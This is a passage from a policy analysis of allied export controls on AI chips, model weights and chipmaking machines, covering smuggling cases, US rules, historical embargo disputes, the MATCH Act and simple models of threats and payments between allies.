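Prosecutors allege that the group also set out thousands of dummy servers for the manufacturer's auditors to find, and later used some of them to prepare for a US government inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded one of the accused and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies.

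An inspector could have exposed the trick by switching on a few servers, but not by counting boxes and reading labels. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, an inspector who tests seven at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only one in ten is a dummy, the inspector needs to test 44 for the same chance. A small inspection can therefore be effective if the warehouse's operators can't choose which servers the inspector tests.

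*Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar case. Taiwanese prosecutors accuse nine people, including an Nvidia employee and two from the server maker Super Micro, of forging papers to show that the servers would stay in Taiwan. Customs officers stopped 56 of the servers, but the other 74 reached buyers in China by a route that included Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. This group also staged a fake data-centre audit, according to *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026).

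Chips could also help to prove where they are. Bills in the US Senate include a proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). One way to do this is to time a signal. A trusted computer sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key built into it, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go there and back, so a reply after t milliseconds means that

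distance ≤ 100 × t kilometres

A reply to Singapore within 10 milliseconds would put the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out Hong Kong, at over 2,500. Neither a dummy nor a real chip still in its box could reply, so silence would be a reason to send an inspector but wouldn't prove smuggling.

### Who is using the chips

Someone the coalition is trying to exclude can still use a chip that stays where its owner said it would. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News. American authorities also suspect it of diverting chips to China, but the company says its business is lawful.

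A US rule covering this kind of remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

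The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres count together if they are networked to work as one. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

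Overseas data centres with customers in the embargoed countries must now identify their users, which gives inspectors a list to check. But the list is only as accurate as the data centres' knowledge of their customers. A Chinese firm might rent through a shell company that hides its real owner, or split its order among unrelated data centres that each stay below the threshold. Splitting the order would make it harder to train a single large model, because the chips would be in unconnected data centres.

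The rule also shows which countries Washington suspects. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need a licence, but the exporter has to report the sale.

### Which allies have the power to act

An ally may look careless because its laws give it little authority to act. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares American export law with that of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The table shows the law as it stood in early 2025.

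| Kind of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| On listed goods, software and technology | Yes | Yes, and they can generally add items on their own |
| On named buyers | Yes, including leading Chinese chip and AI firms | None in the EU, except through sanctions; narrower powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| On unlisted goods for a particular use | Yes, including advanced chipmaking in China | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
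| On services by citizens and firms | Yes, including support for advanced chipmaking in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction, though South Korea and Taiwan restrict some chip work under other laws |
| On foreign-made goods abroad | Yes | No meaningful equivalent |

Japanese firms used one of these gaps after Japan began requiring licences in 2019 to export certain chemicals to South Korea. They made the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea instead, which was legal because Japan's controls did not cover goods that its companies made abroad.

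Enforcement has a similar gap. Mills reports that breaking American chip controls is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors there relied on other charges. According to Stan, eight of the nine defendants are charged with breach of trust and forgery. A smuggler who had not lied in Taiwan might have been much harder to prosecute.

Missing legal powers are only part of the explanation. When the Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023, both used laws they already had, and Japan's dated from 1949. CSIS concludes that their earlier reluctance can't have been entirely a legal problem, and that willingness and enforcement capacity also matter. An inspector would have to ask about capacity directly, since a country's laws don't show how many people check its licence applications. Norway's CoCom partners, for example, couldn't have learned from its export law that only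 six officials oversaw it.

### The case against the transit countries

Southeast Asia appears repeatedly in the smuggling cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds transit points there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes further charges over an alleged plan to send chips to China through Thailand.

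Governments in the region have also acted against suspected smuggling. Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized AI servers worth $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware, and that Singapore has charged another executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers.

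Seizures are ambiguous evidence of how careful a country is, because they increase both when smuggling increases and when officials look harder. Malaysia's seizure was worth only about half a percent of the sales in the American indictment, which could mean that most shipments get through. But a country that had seized nothing might not be checking shipments at all.

Singapore's handling of Megaspeed shows how a country can enforce its own laws without doing what its partners want. Police found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The prime minister said the government was looking at whether the company had broken Singapore's laws, according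 to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). This is a normal position for a sovereign state, but it leaves Washington to deal with breaches of American controls.

The routes also begin outside the transit countries. The server company's co-founder lived in California. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes another alleged conspiracy, in which all four of the accused lived in the United States. An inspector in a transit country might catch the chips, but a seller that checked its customers properly could have stopped them earlier.

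### The case against the equipment suppliers

The Netherlands and Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. CSIS says Chinese buyers stockpiled in the meantime. It cites an analysis of customs data in which China's imports of such equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from those two countries.

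The new controls were also looser than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told the Senate that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Their governments also weren't blacklisting particular Chinese firms or controlling supplies for China's own production of chipmaking machines. Japan did not adopt the American practice of refusing licences by default.

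But the United States also left a gap in its own controls. Its October 2022 rules let Nvidia keep selling China slightly weaker chips, which the Commerce Department later judged "nearly comparable" for training AI models. The department did not restrict these chips until October 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model on one of them, the H800. Counting from October 2022, the United States took twelve months to close its gap, the Netherlands eleven and Japan nine.

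### The case against the United States

Some chips are smuggled into China, but Washington has openly approved the sale of others. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. On 15 January 2026 it stopped presuming it would refuse licences for the much stronger H200 and began reviewing applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

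The sales are allowed only if an outside laboratory tests every shipment and the buyer screens out unauthorised remote users, according to the notice in the Federal Register. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also reports a 25 percent tariff. The computing power exported can't exceed half of what American customers receive, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This limit is generous. If American customers bought 200,000 chips of equal power, 100,000 could go to China, as many as smugglers may have moved through Malaysia.

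A licensed sale does less harm than a smuggled one of the same size, because the government knows who bought the chips and can stop the next shipment. Washington may also have decided that a chip a generation behind Nvidia's best was safe to sell. But a Japanese toolmaker that has to refuse Chinese orders will still notice that Nvidia is allowed to sell to China.

American enforcement has also been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents inspected the company with Singaporean police in June 2025. It added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had acted late, and that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

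Washington has relaxed or muddled other controls too. In November 2025, after trade talks in which China suspended limits on rare-earth exports, it suspended its "Affiliates Rule", which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* describes the exchange. An earlier decision not to enforce a worldwide chip rule left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences. The Commerce Department did not clear this up until a year later, on 31 May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November 2026 rule then formally withdrew the export classification that the United States had created for model weights in January 2025.

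American laboratories have also had breaches. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. This was less serious than copying the model's weights would have been. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology.

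Some of this evidence reflects American openness. Much of the evidence against the United States comes from documents published there, such as Justice Department indictments and Anthropic's risk reports. A country that published no such documents would look more careful even if it were no safer.

Which participant is least careful also depends on what is leaking. American laboratories hold most of the closed models worth stealing, so the weakest link for model weights is probably American, though nobody outside them can say which company. For chipmaking machines, the evidence points to the Netherlands and Japan, mainly because of delays that are now over. For chips, smuggling through Southeast Asia is a serious leak, but American policy may matter more, since one licensing decision can release as many chips as years of smuggling.

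### What an inspection needs to reveal

Allies are unlikely to accept inspectors who could take their trade secrets home, but most of what the coalition needs to know is much less sensitive.

| What inspectors examine | What they need to report | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The security level in the worst category, the number of copies, and whether test thefts succeeded | The model's design and the details of its defences |
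| Chips | Serial numbers, locations, whether sampled chips work, and where the large users have their headquarters | What customers compute and what they pay |
| Governments' enforcement | Staff numbers, licences granted and refused, and the time taken to act on a warning | Intelligence sources and the names of people under investigation |

Secrecy about defences is legitimate because a full description of them would help a thief. RAND accepts that laboratories know things about their security that they can't responsibly share. Anthropic's first risk report under its 2026 policy has a section on weight security but also one redacted appendix, according to the report's contents list. An inspector could read such an appendix and report only whether it supports the grade. The H200 rule already works similarly, with an outside laboratory confirming what a chip can do.

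The result is sensitive because thieves could use a published ranking to choose a target. Suppose five laboratories score 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1. Inspectors could announce only that the lowest score is 1, but then the allies wouldn't know which laboratory to help. It might be better to tell the weak laboratory and its government first, give them a few months to improve, and inform the other governments in confidence if they don't. The delay would leave the weakness open a little longer, but it would give the laboratory less reason to hide it.

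Surprise matters too, since the dummy servers were in place before the inspectors arrived. Equal treatment also matters. Some CoCom members suspected Washington of using the controls to help American firms, and their successors would suspect the same of inspections that exempted the United States. The United States would have to let foreign or jointly appointed inspectors into its laboratories and explain its chip sales if it wanted to ask the same of others.

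Inspectors should also record why security is weak. An agency without enough staff to open crates may need money or training, but these would not help an agency whose ministers have told it to leave a big customer alone.

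## Threatening an ally that will not comply

When an ally's government chooses to be lax, the other allies can try to pressure it into complying by threatening to cut off aid, close a market or apply their own export rules to the ally's firms.

An ally that weighs only costs will give in to a threat if

F × d × c > S

where F is the penalty, d is the chance that the others detect the laxity, c is the chance that they then carry out the threat, and S is what the ally saves by being lax. If laxity saves an ally 10 and the chances of detection and punishment are both 50%, only a penalty of more than 40 will deter it.

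The ally gains more from refusing when the others ask more of it. In the earlier example with stakes of 12, 6 and 2, the third ally prefers a shared level of 2, and any higher level X lowers its payoff by (X − 2)²/2. That loss is 2 at a level of 4 and 8 at a level of 6. With the same even chances, the penalty would have to exceed 8 to move the ally to 4 and 32 to move it to 6. Doubling the extra effort asked of it therefore quadruples the penalty needed.

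Some kinds of laxity are easier to detect than others. Governments publish their export rules, so the other allies will almost certainly notice if one country's rules are weak. They are much less likely to notice that its customs officers aren't opening crates or that one of its laboratories guards its model weights badly. If the chance of detection is 5% instead of 100%, the penalty has to be 20 times as large to deter equally well. Threats are therefore better for getting an ally to change a law than for making its officials or laboratories more careful.

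### Why a partner may not believe the threat

Allies are usually unlikely to carry out a threat against one of their own, because the penalty also weakens a partner whose effort they need. Suppose the first ally punishes the third by cutting the aid it gives. The third, now poorer and perhaps resentful, behaves as if its stake were 1 instead of 2. The shared level falls from 2 to 1, and the first ally's payoff drops from 22 to 11.5. The second ally's payoff drops from 10 to 5.5, even though it did nothing wrong.

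The other two can't make up for this loss by doing more themselves, so they would lose the most by punishing the ally whose carelessness could harm them most.

Punishment can still be worthwhile if it changes the third ally's later behavior. If one year at a level of 1 persuaded the third ally to make an effort of 4 from then on, the first ally would lose 10.5 once and gain 18 in every later year. But the third ally knows that the first will be tempted to forgive it instead, and may wait to see whether the punishment comes.

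A government can make its threat more believable by passing a law that requires it to carry out the threat, or by choosing a penalty that does its partner less harm, and the United States has tried both.

### The Battle Act

The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951 tied American aid to export controls. People called it the Battle Act, after Laurie Battle, the Alabama congressman whose subcommittee drafted it. The House approved it unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

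Under the act, if a country knowingly let arms or atomic materials go to the Soviet bloc, the United States had to end all aid to it, without exception. The same applied to oil, strategic transport equipment and the most important goods for making weapons, except that the president could continue the aid if stopping it would "clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States".

President Truman used this exception four times in the first year. He continued aid to the Netherlands after it allowed oil-drilling equipment to go to Poland, to Italy after it sent a grinding machine to Romania, and to Denmark after it delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union. Britain, France and Italy then shipped another $2.5 million in goods, including ball bearings, boring machines and locomotives. In a letter to Congress on 30 December 1952, Truman said he would continue their aid too (Truman Library,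 1952).

Truman wrote that cutting off the three countries would endanger a $25 billion investment in Western defence over $2.5 million worth of goods that had already been shipped. The comparison is loose, because the United States had already spent the $25 billion and would not have lost all of its value. His other arguments were better. Britain accounted for almost half of European NATO members' defence spending, and NATO's plans relied on all three countries. Aid had also helped Western Europe depend less on Eastern coal and grain. Truman expected that without it the three would sell more strategic goods to the East, which would have defeated the purpose of the act.

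Britain's share of the shipments was worth $583,818. If it had stood to lose $100 million in future aid, a 0.6% chance of losing it would have outweighed the whole value of the goods. Britain must have thought the threat was very unlikely to be carried out, or cared about more than the value of the goods. Truman's letter supports the second explanation. The governments had made these commitments before the embargo lists took effect, and in many cases the Soviet bloc had already sent timber, grain or coal in exchange. The governments feared that breaking their word would help communist propaganda.

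The pressure had some effect. The United States asked the Europeans to freeze the remaining shipments during a joint review, and the Europeans cancelled about a quarter of the outstanding commitments. Truman's officials also knew of no aid recipient that had shipped arms or atomic materials, the goods for which the act allowed no exception. That record is consistent with an automatic penalty deterring better than an optional one, although Western European governments had little wish to arm the Soviet Union anyway.

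American officials had seen the problem before Truman wrote. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Report and Recommendation on Measures Short of Terminating Aid* (1952) found it almost impossible to punish a major aid recipient without harming its contribution to the common defence. It favoured smaller measures, such as withholding export licences or defence contracts. Agencies were already using some of these, but the report doubted that they had achieved much, partly because the country concerned did not always know why it was losing business.

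A staff study from May 1955, filed with the report, advised using pressure only as a last resort, and then preferably implying a threat rather than carrying it out. Implying a threat has fewer downsides, but it works only while the other side thinks the threat might be real.

### When allied governments fought back

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. President Reagan held Moscow responsible and stopped American companies from selling equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The extension was an extraterritorial control, a national export rule applied to foreign firms selling foreign-made goods.

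The American ban affected contracts that European companies had already signed. John Brown, a Scottish engineering firm, was building turbines for the pipeline using a General Electric design. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid John Brown and three other companies from obeying the American order. France ordered Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and West Germany and Italy also backed their firms. A Dutch court ordered the American-owned company Sensor Nederland to deliver seismic equipment that it had withheld because of the ban.

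These governments had changed the companies' calculation. Suppose a sale is worth 3 to a company, and it expects an American penalty of 5 if it goes ahead. It would obey Washington and cancel the sale. But if its own government will fine it 4 for obeying, the lost sale and the fine together cost it 7, which is more than the American penalty, so it will deliver the goods.

Washington carried out its threat and cut several of the companies off from American oil and gas equipment. But in November 1982, less than five months after extending the ban, Reagan lifted it. He announced that the allies had agreed on a common approach to East-West trade, but France promptly denied being part of any such agreement. By 1984, the pipeline was carrying Siberian gas to Western Europe.

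The United States weakened its case by continuing to sell grain to the Soviet Union. Reagan had ended an embargo on grain sales in 1981, and he extended the grain agreement with Moscow the same summer he tried to stop the pipeline. The Europeans could reasonably ask why their engineers should give up contracts when American farmers did not have to. Today's allies can ask a similar question about the Nvidia chips that Washington has allowed China to buy.

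The dispute is strong evidence that an extraterritorial control can fail when allied governments resist it together, but weaker evidence that it always will. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union forbade European companies to comply with them. Total, the French oil company, left Iran anyway, as did other large firms that had more to lose in the United States. An ally's government can protect a company from an American threat only if it can offer a benefit or threaten a penalty just as large.

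### Toshiba and Kongsberg

When news of the propeller machines broke in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. On 30 June the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's products, and the next day the chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation resigned.

The Reagan administration opposed compulsory penalties. Its statement of 18 September (Reagan Library, 1987) put the main blame on weak national export controls, which only the allied governments could fix. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), circulated that month, added the State Department's practical objections that penalties might provoke retaliation and would make the allies less willing to cooperate just as they were improving their controls.

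The State Department also advised Congress not to specify what would trigger a penalty, because exporters could use the list to see how much they could get away with. It preferred to "keep precise standards vague and discretion maximal" while holding out the possibility of severe punishment. However, the Vienna experiment suggests that allies coordinate more easily on a definite standard.

By then Japan and Norway had already moved a long way.

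| | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Against the exporters | Barred Toshiba Machine from trade with the Soviet bloc for a year | Closed Kongsberg Trading |
| Longest prison sentence | Raised from three years to five | Five years, in a bill for September 1987 |
| Time limit for prosecution | Extended to five years | Two years, rising to ten under the same bill |
| Staff | Raised the number of export examiners to 63 | Proposed four more licensing officers and five to ten customs experts |

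Most of the suspects in Norway escaped prosecution because prosecutors had charged only one of the eight when the old time limit ran out on 4 June. Japan's courts were also lenient, and their penalties were too light to deter anyone. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, or about $16,000, for its part in sales worth $28 million, and gave two of its executives suspended sentences.

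Congress passed its own penalties in August 1988, as part of a large trade law. For three years, the law barred the US government from buying from Toshiba Corporation or Kongsberg Trading's parent company, and it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading. These penalties were much milder than the ban the Senate had voted for, and they had exceptions for existing contracts and for equipment the Pentagon needed. American companies that relied on Toshiba's components had lobbied against a wider ban. Norway had announced that it was closing Kongsberg Trading more than a year before the law passed.

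Japan therefore made its reforms after the threats but before the penalties. It had rejected private American complaints throughout 1986 and acted only once the evidence was public and Congress was angry. The threat probably helped a good deal, although the timing does not fit perfectly. Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine at the end of April 1987, and Tokyo announced its first measures two weeks later, well before the Senate vote. Japan also had its own reasons to act, since it relied on the US Navy for protection against Soviet submarines.

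Reagan's officials could tell Tokyo they were holding Congress back, which may have been the most useful part of the arrangement. Congress seemed willing to carry out its threat, and the administration was offering Japan a way to avoid it. The administration helped Toshiba and Kongsberg set up better internal controls, and the US and Japanese navies began joint research to repair the damage.

### How Washington got the Dutch to restrict chipmaking machines

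The dispute over chipmaking machines began in October 2022, when the United States, acting alone, stopped American companies from supplying China's most advanced chip factories and forbade American citizens to help them. American toolmakers lost orders at once, while ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, could keep selling. The United States had given up much of its own trade in these machines before it knew whether its allies would follow.

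| Date | American step | Dutch response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts American equipment, chips and expertise | Talks begin |
| January 2023 | Reaches an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan | Requires licences for the best deep-ultraviolet machines from September 2023 |
| October 2023 | Requires American licences for some of ASML's older machines | Takes over the licensing of these machines in September 2024 |
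| December 2024 | Extends its rules to more foreign-made equipment but exempts countries with similar controls | Keeps its exemption and adds measuring and inspection equipment in 2025 |
| April 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act | Lobbies against it |

Japan also adopted controls on 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. The pressure worked too slowly to prevent Chinese factories from stockpiling machines in the meantime.

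Washington's strongest tool in this dispute is the foreign direct product rule. It extends American export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. In 2020 the United States applied the rule to Huawei, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped taking the company's orders. Taiwan's government did not tell TSMC to defy the rule, whereas Britain had told John Brown to defy American export controls in 1982.

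A related rule covers foreign goods that contain American parts. The United States used it in October 2023 to claim control over some of ASML's older immersion machines if they were going to factories that made advanced chips. Less than a year later, the Dutch government began requiring its own licence for the same models, so that ASML could apply in The Hague instead of Washington.

ASML would find it hard to ignore American rules because the light source in its most advanced machines comes from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013. Washington could stop shipments of these light sources, but then ASML could not finish the machines that make chips for Nvidia and other American companies. The most severe penalty would therefore damage the United States' own supply of AI chips, so a threat to impose it is hard to believe. A fine, or a rule that covers only sales to China, would be easier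 to carry out.

The December 2024 rule exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, but not South Korea or Taiwan. A government could keep its exemption by running strict enough controls of its own, so the rule threatened allies but still let them decide what controls to adopt.

In 2025 American officials also negotiated with both countries to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining machines in Chinese factories, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. A ban on sales does not affect machines already stockpiled in China, but those machines will not run well for long without spare parts and engineers.

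### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would make much of this pressure compulsory. Allies with large chip industries would have 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. The act would cover more deep-ultraviolet machines than the Dutch rules do, as well as the servicing of machines already in China, according to *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (Stanciuc, 2026).

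Supporters think China can't yet replace these machines. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that without them China probably wouldn't be able to make its own chips "for years to come". The quote comes from People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a Chinese state media article hostile to the bill. If Mast is right, allied laxity over these machines does the most harm, because China has no supplier outside the alliance.

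The Dutch have objected to the MATCH Act for months. By late June, cabinet ministers had made their second trip to Washington in a short time to discuss it, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In July, members of Congress moved to add the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this made the MATCH Act much more likely to become law.

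The Dutch then tried to have it taken out again. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that this was the government's main priority, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). If the act passed anyway, he said, the Dutch would tell Washington not to enforce it. "We will not simply be told what to do," he added, as quoted in Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026).

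Other European politicians also objected. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten said his cabinet would send a letter too. He called the bill unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, and said several European countries wanted to act together (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)).

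Congress did not seem moved. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to add all three bills to the defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Negotiators had replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. As of 4 December, Congress was about to publish the package but had not passed it.

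### Why the Dutch might hold out

The bill's penalty is unusual because it is nearly the same as complying. If the Dutch match the American rules, ASML loses Chinese business. If they refuse and Washington carries out its threat, ASML loses the same business and the Dutch government also loses control over its own export policy. Let S be the value of the Chinese business and v the value of that control. The penalty is then S + v, and since everybody can see what the Dutch rules are, the chance of detection is 1. The Dutch will comply only if

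c × (S + v) > S

Suppose the business is worth 9 to the Dutch. If they are 90% sure that Washington will enforce the act, they will comply as long as control is worth more than 1 to them. If they are only 50% sure, control has to be worth more than 9. In September 2024 the American rule was already in force, so enforcement was not in doubt. By taking over the licensing, the Dutch regained some control and lost little.

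Sjoerdsma's request that Washington not enforce the act could have a practical effect. The act would oblige the Commerce Department to impose the controls, but officials would still decide how quickly to write the rules, which licences to grant and whether to prosecute anyone. The Dutch have some reason to expect leniency. Washington took 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed after inspecting it, and it suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal with China.

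The money at stake is large but shrinking as a share of ASML's business. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, according to Stanciuc, but the company expects only about 20% this year. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips has also brought ASML record sales elsewhere, with €11.7 billion in the third quarter. Complying should therefore be getting easier for the Dutch financially, yet they have become more outspoken, and the foreign ministry says its main worry is the bill's reach beyond American borders. This suggests they care a great deal about v, which may make them angrier but also gives them a reason to write the rules themselves before Washington does.

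ASML would also have to consider China's response. In April 2026 Beijing adopted regulations that allow it to take countermeasures when other countries' extraterritorial rules harm Chinese interests. A company that obeyed Washington might therefore face a penalty in China, much as John Brown would have faced one in Britain. A Dutch law could give ASML some cover, since it would be obeying its own government, but Beijing might still punish it.

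The deadline would give Chinese factories time to stockpile the affected machines. If the 150 days start when the president signs the bill, and he signs it on 20 December, the factories would have until 19 May 2027 to buy as many as ASML could deliver, as they did in 2023. The coalition could avoid this by agreeing on temporary limits for those five months, but that would require the cooperation that the threat has strained.

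### What pressure has won, and what it may cost

Supporters of pressure can point to past concessions. The Europeans cancelled a quarter of their outstanding contracts in 1952. Japan and Norway rewrote their laws in 1987, and the Netherlands restricted ASML's machines in 2023 even though it had criticised the American restrictions. Stan says the Dutch have mostly bent to American pressure so far, and notes that they have tightened their controls several times since 2023.

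The alliances also survived each of these quarrels. CoCom lasted 12 years after the pipeline dispute, and in 1987 the State Department credited its members with six years of effort to improve their controls. Officials who warn that a threat will wreck cooperation have often been too pessimistic, as Dulles was about Britain and the China list. An American negotiator could reasonably conclude that allies complain loudly and then do most of what Washington wants.

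The allies moved, however, when they could make the change themselves, by cancelling their own contracts, passing their own laws or issuing their own licences. When Washington gave orders directly to companies in their countries in 1982, the allies fought back. The MATCH Act combines these approaches by giving allies 150 days to act before the orders begin. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Washington is unlikely to show such restraint for long, because the United States has more at stake in its rivalry with China than its partners do, the partners have more to lose in trade, and American politicians gain by outdoing one another in toughness.

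The more lasting danger is that companies will stop using American technology. The foreign direct product rule works only because foreign manufacturers depend on American tools and parts, and each use of the rule gives them a reason to find replacements. If the rules cost a company $1 billion in profit a year and replacing its American parts would cost $6 billion, switching is worthwhile once the company expects the rules to last more than six years. A law with no end date is therefore more likely than a short embargo to make companies switch.

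This has happened before with satellites. After Congress tightened export controls on them in the late 1990s, the French company Alcatel developed a satellite that it could launch on Chinese rockets because it was advertised as free of restricted American parts. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, gave up the product in about 2013, after American investigators found that some of the parts were subject to American controls after all.

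ASML would find it even harder to replace the Californian light source in its extreme-ultraviolet machines, because that light source took many years to develop. But the MATCH Act matters most for the older deep-ultraviolet machines, since ASML has never shipped the extreme-ultraviolet ones to China. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, already makes light sources for the older machines, so American leverage is weaker there.

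China has an even stronger reason to find substitutes. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, since ASML profits from those sales, but Huawei's experience supports him. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Huawei adapted to American restrictions and came back arguably stronger, with more technology of its own.

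How much this matters depends on how long containment has to last. Designing a new light source or lithography machine may take a decade. If the allies mainly need to hold their lead for the next three or four years, while defenders prepare for more dangerous AI, Washington can use its leverage now and accept having less of it in the 2030s. If they expect to need these controls for as long as CoCom lasted, Washington would be wiser to threaten rarely and let the other allies write their own rules.

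## Paying an ally to comply

When the Netherlands restricts exports of chipmaking machines, ASML loses sales and every ally becomes safer. The other allies can threaten the Dutch until they accept the loss, or they can pay part of it.

In the earlier example, with stakes of 12, 6 and 2, the third ally won't go beyond a shared level of 2. Moving all three allies to a level of 6 would lower its payoff by 8, from 2 to −6. The first ally would gain 32 and the second 8. Any payment to the third ally between 8 and 40 can therefore leave all three better off.

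The third ally might take the money and stay at 2, however. Suppose that the others withhold the payment, T, only if they detect this, and that they detect it with probability q. The third ally gains T − 8 if it complies and an average of (1 − q)T if it cheats, so it will comply only if

T ≥ 8/q

If q is one half, the payment has to be at least 16. If q is below one fifth, it has to be more than 40, which is more than the move is worth to the other two. The table compares this with a smaller request, a move from 2 to 4, which costs the third ally 2 and is worth 24 to the other two.

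| Chance of detection | Payment for a level of 4 | What the payers gain overall | Payment for a level of 6 | What the payers gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 22 | 8 | 32 |
| 50% | 4 | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| 20% | 10 | 14 | 40 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 80 | −40 |

Allies that can't inspect one another well should therefore ask for less. Like threats, payments work better for changing published export rules than for making customs officers more careful.

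A threat that works costs nothing, whereas a payment costs money every year the ally complies. But an ally has more reason to believe that the payers will withhold a payment than that they will carry out a threat, because withholding it saves them money. This is less true of aid that also serves another purpose, which is why Truman kept aiding allies that had broken the embargo. A payment for security effort alone would be easier to stop.

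### Who pays, and who pretends to need paying

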